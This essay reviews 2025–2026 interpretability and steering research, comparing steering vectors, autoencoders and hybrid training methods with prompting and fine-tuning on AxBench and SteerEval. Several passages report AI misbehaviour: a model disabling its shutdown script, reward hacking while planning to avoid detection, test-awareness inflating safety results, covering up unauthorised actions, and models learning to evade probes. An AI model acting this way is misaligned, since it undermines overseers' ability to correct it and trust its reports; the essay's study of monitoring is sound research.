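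AI agents can now run experiments on neurons in addition to labeling them. In the study by Tigges and colleagues, agents investigated neurons and described each in ordinary language. A second model, given only the description, could judge with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which made the test easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects. Guided by the descriptions, a model also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

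In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain activations without labelling separate features. They train one copy of a model to explain an activation in writing and another copy to reconstruct the activation from that text. Agents with this tool did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

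Both studies concern reading a model, which is easier to automate than controlling one. There is less evidence on control, but AI systems have begun to do that work too. A Claude agent selected steering neurons for Shone and Dunlap, and GPT-6 Astra edited a small model's weights to improve its maths. According to *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (2026), that edit amounts to activation steering.

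Barez proposes automating the whole repair but reports no results. An agent would turn an expert's complaint into hypotheses, locate the components responsible, try several edits in parallel and keep the one that fixes the fault with the least damage. For the hair-colour bias, an "investigator" model would read the medical model's activations and answer the question "Is hair color influencing this decision?" The system would then use gradient descent to change the medical model's weights until the investigator's answer was no. This method is a hybrid of the two families, and it carries a known risk. McGrath concedes that when developers naively train a model against a probe, the model learns to evade the probe and keeps the behaviour.

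AI labour speeds up training research as well, since agents can write examples, build graders and tune settings. For interpretability to catch up, it has to gain more. The most plausible reason that it might is that people's time makes up a larger share of its costs. If AI can take over a share s of the research time and do that part k times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

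Suppose AI agents work ten times faster than people. If labour takes up 90% of the time in interpretability and 50% in training research, interpretability speeds up about 5.3 times and training research about 1.8 times. These shares are only illustrative, but it makes sense that interpretability would gain more than research on large training runs, where researchers wait weeks for computers to finish. Many interpretability experiments only require running text through a finished model. Ho stresses that researchers can inspect any part of a network and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which biologists can't do with a brain.

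The difference shrinks for the jobs on which the two families compete. Reducing sycophancy in a small model took about a minute of computation, so most of the effort went into designing the data and the tests, which agents can also do. Interpretability may have another advantage, because once agents have described every neuron in a model, their catalogue can serve many later corrections, whereas each fine-tuning job needs its own examples. But laboratories replace their models often, and McGrath lists changes in the meaning of a model's components during training as an unsolved problem. A catalogue may therefore go out of date before it has saved more work than it took to make.

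### From improving to overtaking

The premises give good reasons to expect better interpretability but weaker reasons to expect it to replace training, and most people who advance them do not predict that it will. Amodei compares interpretability to an MRI scan, which a doctor uses to diagnose a disease and later to check whether the prescribed drug is working. In this comparison, training is the drug. Anthropic's goal for 2027 was likewise to detect most model problems reliably, which would still leave the question of how to fix them.

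McGrath wants to use a model's internals to steer its training. In the pirate example, simply removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model learns the same thing from the data in another way. McGrath concludes that interpretability should not work against gradient descent, and considers putting more computation into it consistent with Sutton's "bitter lesson". If Goodfire succeeds, training will improve, and separate methods will have to perform better to compete with it.

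Barez's agenda comes closest to predicting that control through internals will overtake training, at least for corrections. Barez rates the robustness of instruction tuning as low and that of reinforcement learning from human feedback as medium, and expects removing the components that produce a behaviour to be highly robust. Barez reasons that no prompt can bring back a behaviour the model can no longer compute. For this to hold, all the components must be found, including any that could take over the same function. To test robustness directly, Barez proposes counting how many training examples it takes to restore a removed behaviour and comparing that with the number needed after ordinary instruction tuning.

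## The case that the two will merge, and how laboratories use internals now

Many researchers who work on models' internals expect their methods to support training rather than compete with it. They expect training to keep shaping models, while researchers use interpretability to find out what training has done and to supply some of the signals that guide it. Amodei's comparison with an MRI scan and McGrath's pirate example suggest a similar view.

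The standard for success is lower under this forecast. A diagnosis, or a method that combines the two families, only has to leave the developer better off than training and output tests alone would, while a steering vector meant to replace fine-tuning has to match it.

### Two teams change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) why it had stopped trying to reverse engineer neural networks in near-complete detail. In its new approach, "pragmatic interpretability", the team chooses a problem that matters for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, and then uses whatever method solves it.

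One of their reasons is that the useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding, and near-complete reverse engineering still looked far out of reach. They don't rule out that it would work with more time, but they think AGI may come fairly soon. Another reason is that researchers no longer have to guess what dangerous behaviour might look like. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that researchers could study considerably more problems by experiment than a year earlier because the models had improved.

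The team had also found it easy to fool itself. It had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs as judged by technical metrics, and learned more once it tried them on practical tasks. It now ties each project to a "proxy task", which stands in for the real goal and has a result that can be measured on today's models. Researchers may explore freely at first, but the team tries to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is working.

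They also try the easiest method first, and one of their own cases needed no internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that the machine would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, which looks like self-protection, even after a plain request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and found that it could not reconcile finishing the problems with allowing the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Segerie, who thinks most jobs are easier without interpretability, could cite this case without objection from Nanda and colleagues.

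A year later, on 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had mainly aimed to break models into components and explain how these work together. Over the past year it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new research that describes what models do at other levels of abstraction.

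Lindsey puts less weight on past disappointments than DeepMind's team does and more on new demand. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's outputs and chain of thought, which may stop working as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

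The other demand comes from incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was computing when it acted and which part of the situation drove its choice, and the transcript may not answer either question.

Lindsey's summary of the team's directions includes monitoring for unspoken misalignment, tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, and basic research on how models think and generalise. A developer could use all of this work to decide how to train a model, but none of it is a training method. The two statements are good evidence of where well-informed people are putting their effort. Whether that effort pays off depends on what the teams have done with internals so far.

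### What Anthropic has used internals for

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team found a steering vector for evaluation awareness. When they subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

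Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested is the strongest candidate so far for a task where using internals works better than training or prompting. Telling the model that it is not in a test raises the subject the tester wants to avoid. Fine-tuning the awareness away would produce a second model, whose results might not carry over to the one awaiting release. With a steering vector, the tester keeps the weights that customers will get and switches the intervention off afterwards. SAE features, a more elaborate tool, did no better here than simple steering.

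The true rate in ordinary use could be higher than 8%, because the vector removed only part of the awareness. It could also be lower, because changing the activations can itself cause bad behaviour. Comparing the results with those from random vectors of the same size is one way to check for this. The vector was used in testing Sonnet 4.5 and was not part of the released model.

**Tracing a fault to its source.** Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Anthropic investigated with natural language autoencoders, the tool in which one copy of a model describes an activation in words and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The training minimises the rebuilding error:

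error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The first copy learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. The second learns by ordinary regression. Nothing in this formula requires the descriptions to be readable or true. To keep them readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of text and then penalised drift during the main training. After training on the summaries alone, the second copy could recover about 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. The main training raised that to between 60% and 80%.

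In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions contained references to the new language well before the model used it. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

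A finding like this can affect the released model only through training, because the remedy is to repair the data. The tool helped researchers decide where to look. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account for general readers, likewise says that the tool helped researchers find the data responsible.

The descriptions need checking because they contain some false claims. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model writes next. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet and seemed to have already chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations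 and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme about half the time, occasionally with odd results such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". This shows a causal link between the descriptions and the model's output, but the method is still far from dependable control.

**Catching reward hacking.** A model hacks its reward when it scores well on a training task without doing what the task was meant to teach. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on one task, and according to Anthropic, descriptions of its activations showed it considering how to avoid detection. Researchers found this by reading training records while auditing the model before release.

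A developer could take such readings throughout training as an activation monitor, and Lindsey wants interpretability to catch misbehaviour as it happens, in training and in use. A monitor affects the released model only if the developer acts on what it flags, for instance by closing the loophole in the task or by penalising the flagged answers. Penalising the answers raises a problem discussed below.

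Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document that reports its tests of the model, includes readings of the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readings show no sign of evaluation awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak, or the awareness is not linked to anything the model did. Scores of 6 or higher mean the readings connect the awareness to a specific choice.

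For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The trend is easier to trust than the percentages themselves, because nobody can check directly what a model takes its situation to be. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only test whether their readings changed as expected. As expected, signs of evaluation awareness were more common in test transcripts than in real use, and less common after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

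cheema's main complaint is that the system card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. A reader who learns that it shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts still can't tell how much to discount the results. The subtraction on Sonnet 4.5 gave a rough answer to that question because it changed the internal state and measured what followed. Reading internals and intervening on them are therefore both necessary for an audit of this kind. As with Sonnet 4.5, the readings on Mythos 5.2 concerned its testing and did not alter the model.

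### Putting internals into the training run

The uses above do not change training. Hybrid methods use a model's internals during training, and the finished model then works without any intervention. There are at least four such methods.

**Steering towards a trait during fine-tuning.** Preventative steering adds a persona vector, a steering vector for a character trait such as flattery, to a model's activations during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning that trait. Suppose a developer's examples contain useful knowledge in a flattering tone, and the model would fit them best if its activations moved 5 units along the flattery direction. In ordinary fine-tuning, gradient descent adjusts the weights until they produce those 5 units. If the developer adds the 5 units with the persona vector, the weights don't have to change to produce them, and the model can still learn the useful knowledge.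 The developer removes the vector after training, and the model is no more flattering than before.

Subtracting the flattery vector during training would make the model more flattering once the subtraction stopped, because the weights would have to produce 10 units to fit the data equally well. Real networks are messier than this example, and a trait may not lie along one fixed direction. The developer also has to know which trait to guard against.

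**Removing a concept during fine-tuning.** Concept ablation takes the opposite approach. If u is a direction of length 1 that represents an unwanted concept, the developer deletes that part of every activation while training runs:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

The term in brackets measures how strongly the activation points along u. Later layers never receive this component, so the model cannot fit the examples by increasing it. After training, the developer also removes the deletion step. Nanda and colleagues include this method among their examples of focused projects. The method suits cases such as emergent misalignment, where the developer wants to keep the narrow lesson.

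Preventative steering removes the pressure on the model to learn a trait, because the added vector already supplies whatever the training data call for. Ablation leaves that pressure in place and blocks only one direction, so the model might learn to represent the concept along another. McGrath's attempt to remove the pirate directions failed in a similar way.

**Rewarding an internal reading.** In reinforcement learning, a developer can add a score computed from activations to the usual reward:

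total reward = reward for the answer + λ × internal score

The internal score might come from a probe that detects whether the model is unsure of a claim it is stating as fact, and λ sets the score's weight. This lets the developer reward something that a grader could not see in the text. This method depends more than the others on the probe staying accurate as the model changes.

**Using a steering vector as a training signal.** In October 2026, Chen, Vyas and colleagues, in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, tried to improve ability rather than prevent a bad trait. They started from a weakness of supervised fine-tuning, which is that the model trains on reference answers somebody else wrote, and these are phrased differently from the answers it will produce in use.

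Their method for fine-tuning has five steps:

1. The untrained model answers every training question once.
2. The researchers run its answer and the reference answer through the model and average the activations over each answer at a middle layer.
3. They subtract one average from the other. The result points from where the model's own answer lies to where the reference lies.
4. During training, they turn the activations slightly in that direction at every token of the reference answer, while LoRA adjusts the weights as usual.
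5. At test time, they use the trained model with no vector.

They compared this with the same LoRA training without a vector, on school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), short programming problems (MBPP) and questions that need several reasoning steps (StrategyQA). The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when each question has its own vector.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP | StrategyQA |
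|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | +5.0 | +2.6 | −1.4 | +0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.3 | +4.2 | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +4.6 | +2.8 | +2.0 | +1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.3 | +2.4 | +0.4 | −1.6 |

The gains on maths are useful, given that the method adds no computation when the finished model runs. They depend on the direction of the vectors. On GSM8K, the smallest Qwen model scored 4.3 points lower with random vectors than with plain fine-tuning. The improvement reached 12% when the reference answers came from a stronger model that reasons at length before answering, presumably because those answers differ most from what the model being trained would write.

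The weak Llama results come largely from the choice of layer. Chen and colleagues chose the strength of the push using the smallest Qwen model and kept the same settings for every model, but Llama did better with other layers, which a short trial run could identify. Programming results were harder to improve, because the direction towards the reference solution can conflict with the direction towards code that passes the tests. All the runs, with or without vectors, used one learning rate and a single pass through the data, so better-tuned plain fine-tuning might close part of the gap.

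The reinforcement-learning version addresses a different waste. In a common algorithm, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer's reward r becomes an "advantage" relative to the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so the model learns to prefer the right ones. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Chen and colleagues took a direction that separates correct answers from incorrect ones and used it to shift the advantages of the wrong answers. The model can then learn from groups with no correct answer, and the benefit carried over to maths tests that it had not trained on.

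The supervised result seems to conflict with preventative steering. In preventative steering, researchers add a vector so that the model won't learn what the vector represents. In the supervised result, they add a vector pointing toward the reference answers, and the model learns more from those answers. Both could be true if the vector accounts for the difference in style between the model's answers and the reference answers, leaving the weights to learn the mathematics. The gain disappeared when the researchers added the vector again at test time, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

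The supervised version also shows how far the two can merge without much interpretation. Nobody has to say what the difference between two answers represents, so the method counts as training under the definition used so far. Preventative steering and concept ablation have a better claim to be interpretability, because somebody has to name the trait or concept and find its direction, though gradient descent still makes most of the changes to the model.

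### The risk of rewarding a clean reading

The main objection to hybrids is that training against an internal signal may make the signal unreliable. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about natural language autoencoders, warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking readings would encourage it to satisfy the autoencoder, making the tool less useful for audits. McGrath concedes that probes carry the same risk.

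A model can earn such a reward by dropping the behaviour or by representing it in a way that the probe misses. Gradient descent favours whichever change is easier. A simple probe measures one direction among thousands, so a small change in how the model represents the behaviour could be enough to avoid detection. The developer would then have a model that still misbehaves and a monitor that shows no problem, which is worse than having no monitor.

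This danger is greatest when rewards are computed from the model's internals. Preventative steering, concept ablation and the supervised version of Chen and colleagues' method all fix their directions before training, and their loss depends only on the text. Training therefore doesn't directly reward a cleaner internal reading, although ablation can push a useful concept into other directions. Repairing faulty data, as in the language-switching case, is even less risky because it removes the cause of the behaviour without pushing the model to represent it differently.

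A developer who uses a probe to compute rewards can run it on a frozen copy of the model. The copy reads the answers written by the model in training, so changes to that model's activations can't affect the score. The model could still learn to write text that misleads the copy, but people could inspect that text. A developer can also keep some monitors out of training and reserve them for audits. This helps only if the reserved monitors can detect behaviours that the others miss, and two probes that read similar directions may fail together.

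Using internals only for diagnosis still creates some selection pressure. If a laboratory retrains a model each time an audit finds a problem and stops when the audit is clean, it is selecting for models that pass. But this selection happens only a few times per model, while gradient descent makes thousands of updates. The objection is therefore serious for rewards based on internals but much weaker for audits, which make up most of Anthropic's published uses.

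### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

Researchers who take the pragmatic approach can also learn to satisfy a measure without achieving the goal behind it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing that it ought to lie now. The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail against a model that deceives with any skill. Today's models will also differ from the ones the research is meant to prepare for, so every proxy is imperfect from the start.

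They recommend keeping the real goal in mind, checking regularly for ways that success on the task could mislead, and replacing the task when it does. Some tasks are harder to game than others. In one they recommend, researchers fine-tune a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it. To succeed, the colleagues have to learn something true about the model. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose during ordinary training.

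Focusing on measurable tasks may also draw researchers away from discoveries that nobody can plan. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true, and members of their own team disagree about how much open-ended research to support. They reply that curiosity-driven work already attracts more interpretability researchers than its results justify, so the next researcher should probably lean towards practical work. They describe Lindsey's team as working more loosely, exploring interesting questions with every tool at hand and using objective tasks mainly as a final check. That team produced the evaluation-awareness vector, which Nanda and colleagues use as their leading example of pragmatic interpretability.

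## Steering scores against prompting and fine-tuning, 2025 to 2026

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested steering on a few behaviours at a time, and each group used its own data and measures. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on one test with hundreds of concepts, and steering scored far below the other two. By May 2026, the best steering methods had outscored both prompting and LoRA on the same test. Nearly all of that gain came from methods that fit an intervention to examples by gradient descent. Steering vectors that depend on someone identifying a concept have improved much less.

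### The starting point in January 2025

In AxBench, a model has to answer an ordinary instruction and include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer. The concepts are labels of SAE features in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 for each of two layers per model. For every concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that include it, and the model under test wrote 72 ordinary answers for contrast. Each example cost less than $0.00006, or under a cent per concept.

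A language model acting as judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on three questions: does it include the concept, does it follow the instruction, and is it fluent? The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, steered Gemma 2 9B towards alcohol and asked it for "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking. The judge gave the answer 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score was the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. When they steered the model towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended the Forbidden City. The judge gave that answer 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 1 for fluency. Its score was 0, because a zero on any of the three marks makes the whole score zero, although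 their ordinary average is 1.

This rule penalizes steering, because a push strong enough to bring up the concept can also make the model's answer stray from the question. Wu and colleagues found that with every steering method, the model followed instructions less well as the strength increased. They therefore tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and tested it on five others. Prompting and fine-tuning had no strength to adjust. For prompting, another language model wrote one prompt per concept.

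The table gives the average scores out of 2.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

LoReFT is the low-rank form of representation fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for detecting and producing a concept. Both methods are hybrids because gradient descent fits them to example answers. Difference of means and SAE features, the two methods in the table that rely on identifying a concept, reached only 27% and 18% of prompting's score.

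Prompting's score rose by half from the smaller model to the larger one. The scores for difference of means and SAE features did not change, and ReFT-r1's fell slightly. This fits the sceptics' claim that better models make prompting harder to beat, but the larger model did not help ordinary fine-tuning either, as LoRA's score also fell slightly.

AxBench also tests how well each method detects a concept in a text, and the ranking is very different from the one for steering. A linear probe scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, slightly better than asking a language model. When Wu and colleagues used the same probe's weights as a steering vector, it scored only 0.098 out of 2, so finding where the model represents a concept gave them almost no control over it.

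### Choosing better features

The SAEs scored poorly partly because of their feature labels. AxBench used automatically generated labels, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge often describe particular tokens and miss broader ideas. When they instead chose features by how well each one detected the concept in the training examples, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

Steering with SAEs works better when features are chosen by their effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov chose features this way in *SAEs are good for steering – if you select the right features* (2025) and scored 0.546 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.191 for the original SAE method at the same layer and 0.602 for LoRA. Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons steer about as well as trained methods, which also suggests that results depend heavily on picking the right unit.

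Jørgensen and Hansen used labels written by people. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched SAE features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags:

1. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fires.
2. They checked how well a high share predicts each tag.
3. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, as well as features with little sign of being able to steer.
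4. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one separately.

On several forums, the selected features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline but worse than prompting. Dropping the check for steering ability made little difference, so a good match with human tags was mostly enough for choosing features.

This is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first appears. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original AxBench concepts and did not train LoRA on the forum tags. The tags are simpler, and prompting scored higher on them than on AxBench's labels, so LoRA might have too. Their method also starts from the features and looks for a topic that fits each one, so topics without a good feature drop out of the test. A developer instead starts from a behaviour and needs a feature for it. The method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well. Jørgensen and Hansen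 describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

### Learning the strength along with the direction

In AxBench, a steering vector fitted directly to the desired answers by gradient descent scored 0.026, the lowest of all the methods. This looked odd because LoReFT learned from the same answers and scored 0.741. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of the problem came from how the steering strength was set. AxBench fixed the strength at 1 and trained only the direction, while Bao and colleagues trained both.

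What the model receives is the product of the strength α and the direction v. If one training step changes them by Δα and Δv, the product changes by

Δ(αv) = Δα · v + α · Δv + Δα · Δv

If any of these terms grows too large, training becomes unstable. If the first or second term nearly vanishes, the strength or the direction effectively stops changing. Bao and colleagues calculated how the terms grow with n, the number of entries in the vector. All three stay at a reasonable size if the learning rate for the strength is proportional to √n and the learning rate for the direction is proportional to 1/√n. A developer has to tune the constants once for each layer of a model, and can then train vectors for any number of concepts without searching for a strength each time.

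Training the strength instead of fixing it at 1 raised the scores of learned vectors from 0.072 to 0.736 on Gemma 2 2B and from 0.024 to 0.821 on Gemma 2 9B. The early AxBench scores therefore understated what a single vector can do.

Bao and colleagues also made a prompt-only version that adds the vector to just four tokens, two at the start of the user's prompt and two at the end. This still changes the answer because attention carries information from the steered tokens to later ones. The prompt-only version harmed the model's general ability less than steering every token did.

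Their best version combines both changes with the training objective of RePS, the method from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that narrowed the gap with prompting in 2025. The table shows overall scores out of 2.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| RePS vector on every token | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
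| Prompt-only vector | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

These numbers weaken the claim that prompting's lead over steering grows as models improve. Steering scores rose with each increase in model size, while prompting scores did not rise between 9 and 32 billion parameters. But three models are weak evidence of a trend, especially when the largest comes from a different family. Bao and colleagues also tested only 100 concepts on the largest model and did not train LoRA on it.

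Steering's lead over prompting disappeared on longer inputs. Bao and colleagues tried the same steering on maths questions with prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Many products give their models instructions and documents at least that long. Prompting scored 1.47 on Qwen and 1.33 on Gemma 2 9B, while the prompt-only vector scored 1.08 and 0.58. Steering did better than prompting, however, when the user's message told the model to avoid the concept.

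### Copying what a prompt does

Heyman and Vandeputte also trained a version of their token-by-token, prompt-imitating steering that pushes the activations at every layer, and this version had their best AxBench scores. Gradient descent trains all the pushes together to minimise the squared difference between the resulting activations and those a prompt produces.

On one layer's list of 500 concepts, this version scored 0.871 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B. Prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075, and LoRA scored 0.641 and 0.602. HyperSteer, a steering method that trains a second network to produce an intervention from the user's prompt and a description of the wanted behaviour, had already passed prompting in June 2025, with scores of 0.742 and 1.091.

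Steering trained to imitate prompting can outperform it because of the examples it learns from. The AxBench examples came from a stronger model than Gemma, so they were probably better than Gemma's own prompted answers. In their other experiments, Heyman and Vandeputte used the model's own prompted answers and mostly discarded those that were incoherent or lacked the desired behaviour. On AxBench, the steered models included the concept more reliably, but the smaller one gave noticeably less relevant answers.

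Their tests on personality traits show how much the learning adds. They steered models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and scored the strength of each trait from 0 to 100 when the steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
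| Learned pushes, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Instructions about format were harder. Gemma 2 9B followed 86% of them when they were in its prompt and 11% when it received neither an instruction nor steering. A single learned vector with constant strength raised the 11% to 13%, and the best of Heyman and Vandeputte's methods raised it to 72%. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a vector for the general instruction cannot convey. The model followed the most instructions, 93%, when the instruction in its prompt was combined with a learned push at one layer.

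A method of this kind is close to a compressed prompt. In the version that copies activations, someone must first write a prompt that works, and gradient descent then turns its effect into a small set of numbers. Such a method could help move some of a thousand instructions out of a crowded prompt, as Geiger suggested in 2024. But these experiments steer towards one target at a time, so they don't show whether hundreds of such interventions would work together.

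### Broad traits and exact words

Difference of means did poorly in the tests so far, but it can match prompting when the target is broad. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* introduced SteerEval in March 2026 to test the same aim at three levels of detail. For example, a model should express an attitude of autonomy at the first level, do so by presenting decisions as its own choice at the second, and use the word "self-authored" at the third.

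SteerEval has 72 concepts, spread evenly across personality, sentiment and features of language. It uses AxBench's three questions and harmonic mean, but the judge marks each answer from 0 to 4. The table shows scores for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three subject areas.

| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
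| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Difference of means matches a plain prompt on broad aims, with only its strength fitted to outputs. It does no better than the unsteered model on exact wording, likely because an average over many activations captures the general character of the answers and hardly changes with a single required word. RePS, which trains its vector on the text the model should produce, recovers more than half of prompting's score.

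Steering matches prompting less clearly on broad aims in other models. A plain prompt scored slightly higher than difference of means on Qwen 2.5 7B (2.75 to 2.69) and Llama 3.1 8B (2.85 to 2.68). Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its scores to 3.08 and 3.33. SteerEval also has no fine-tuning baseline, so it cannot show whether steering competes with training at any of the three levels.

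SteerEval helps explain why difference of means scores low on AxBench, whose concepts come from SAE labels and so tend to be narrow. SteerEval also uses more closely matched examples. Each pair answers the same question in nearly the same words, one with the trait and one with its opposite, while AxBench compares answers that contain a concept with answers to other instructions. The closer pairs probably give a cleaner direction because they differ less in unrelated subject matter.

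Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, also used difference-of-means directions, but steered the activation only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. They then let the model write without further intervention. After steering at one token, a model asked for drug synthesis steps began its reply with "Sorry" and went on to refuse.

They explain this through attention. Suppose later tokens read from several steered positions, each with strength λ. One push can have a similar effect if its strength is

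β = λ × (attention to all the steered positions) / (attention to the single position)

If a later token attends equally to five positions, each steered with a strength of 2, steering a single position with a strength of 10 should have about the same effect. Of the strengths that Zhu and Zhu tried in OLMo 3 7B, the one predicted this way came closest to reproducing the effect of steering at many positions.

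They compared this prefix steering with prompting on two Qwen 3 models and two OLMo 3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The results depended on the task:

- Prompting did well at producing positive sentiment, politeness and maths answers in a box.
- Steering gave stronger control over refusing harmful requests and over writing the final maths answer in plain text.

The two maths tasks differ only in whether the answer should be boxed. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box their answers anyway, so an instruction has to overcome a habit only when it tells them not to. Steering may be most useful against habits that resist instructions. Overcoming such habits is also a common reason to fine-tune a model, but Zhu and Zhu did not test fine-tuning. A more elaborate prompt might also have done better, as the worked examples did in Bhalla and Gligorić's study of sycophancy.

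### How much of the gap has closed

Most of the methods have scores on the same 500 AxBench concepts for Gemma 2 9B, so each score can be given as a share of LoRA's 0.602 and of prompting's 1.075. The last three rows come from other tests, each with its own prompting score.

| Method | Test | Share of LoRA | Share of prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature, chosen by label | AxBench, Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 18% |
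| Difference of means | AxBench, Gemma 2 9B | 53% | 30% |
| SAE feature, chosen by effect on output | AxBench, Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 51% |
| ReFT-r1 | AxBench, Gemma 2 9B | 105% | 59% |
| RePS vector | AxBench, Gemma 2 9B | 148% | 83% |
| Prompt-only vector | AxBench, Gemma 2 9B | 150% | 84% |
| HyperSteer | AxBench, Gemma 2 9B | 181% | 101% |
| Learned copy of prompting, all layers | AxBench, Gemma 2 9B | 186% | 104% |
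| Prompt-only vector | AxBench, Qwen 2.5 32B | not tested | 104% |
| Difference of means, broad aim | SteerEval, Gemma 2 9B | not tested | 101% |
| Difference of means, exact wording | SteerEval, Gemma 2 9B | not tested | 3% |

Jørgensen and Hansen's features have no row because nobody trained LoRA on their concepts. Zhu and Zhu measured control and general ability separately, so their results do not give a single score to compare.

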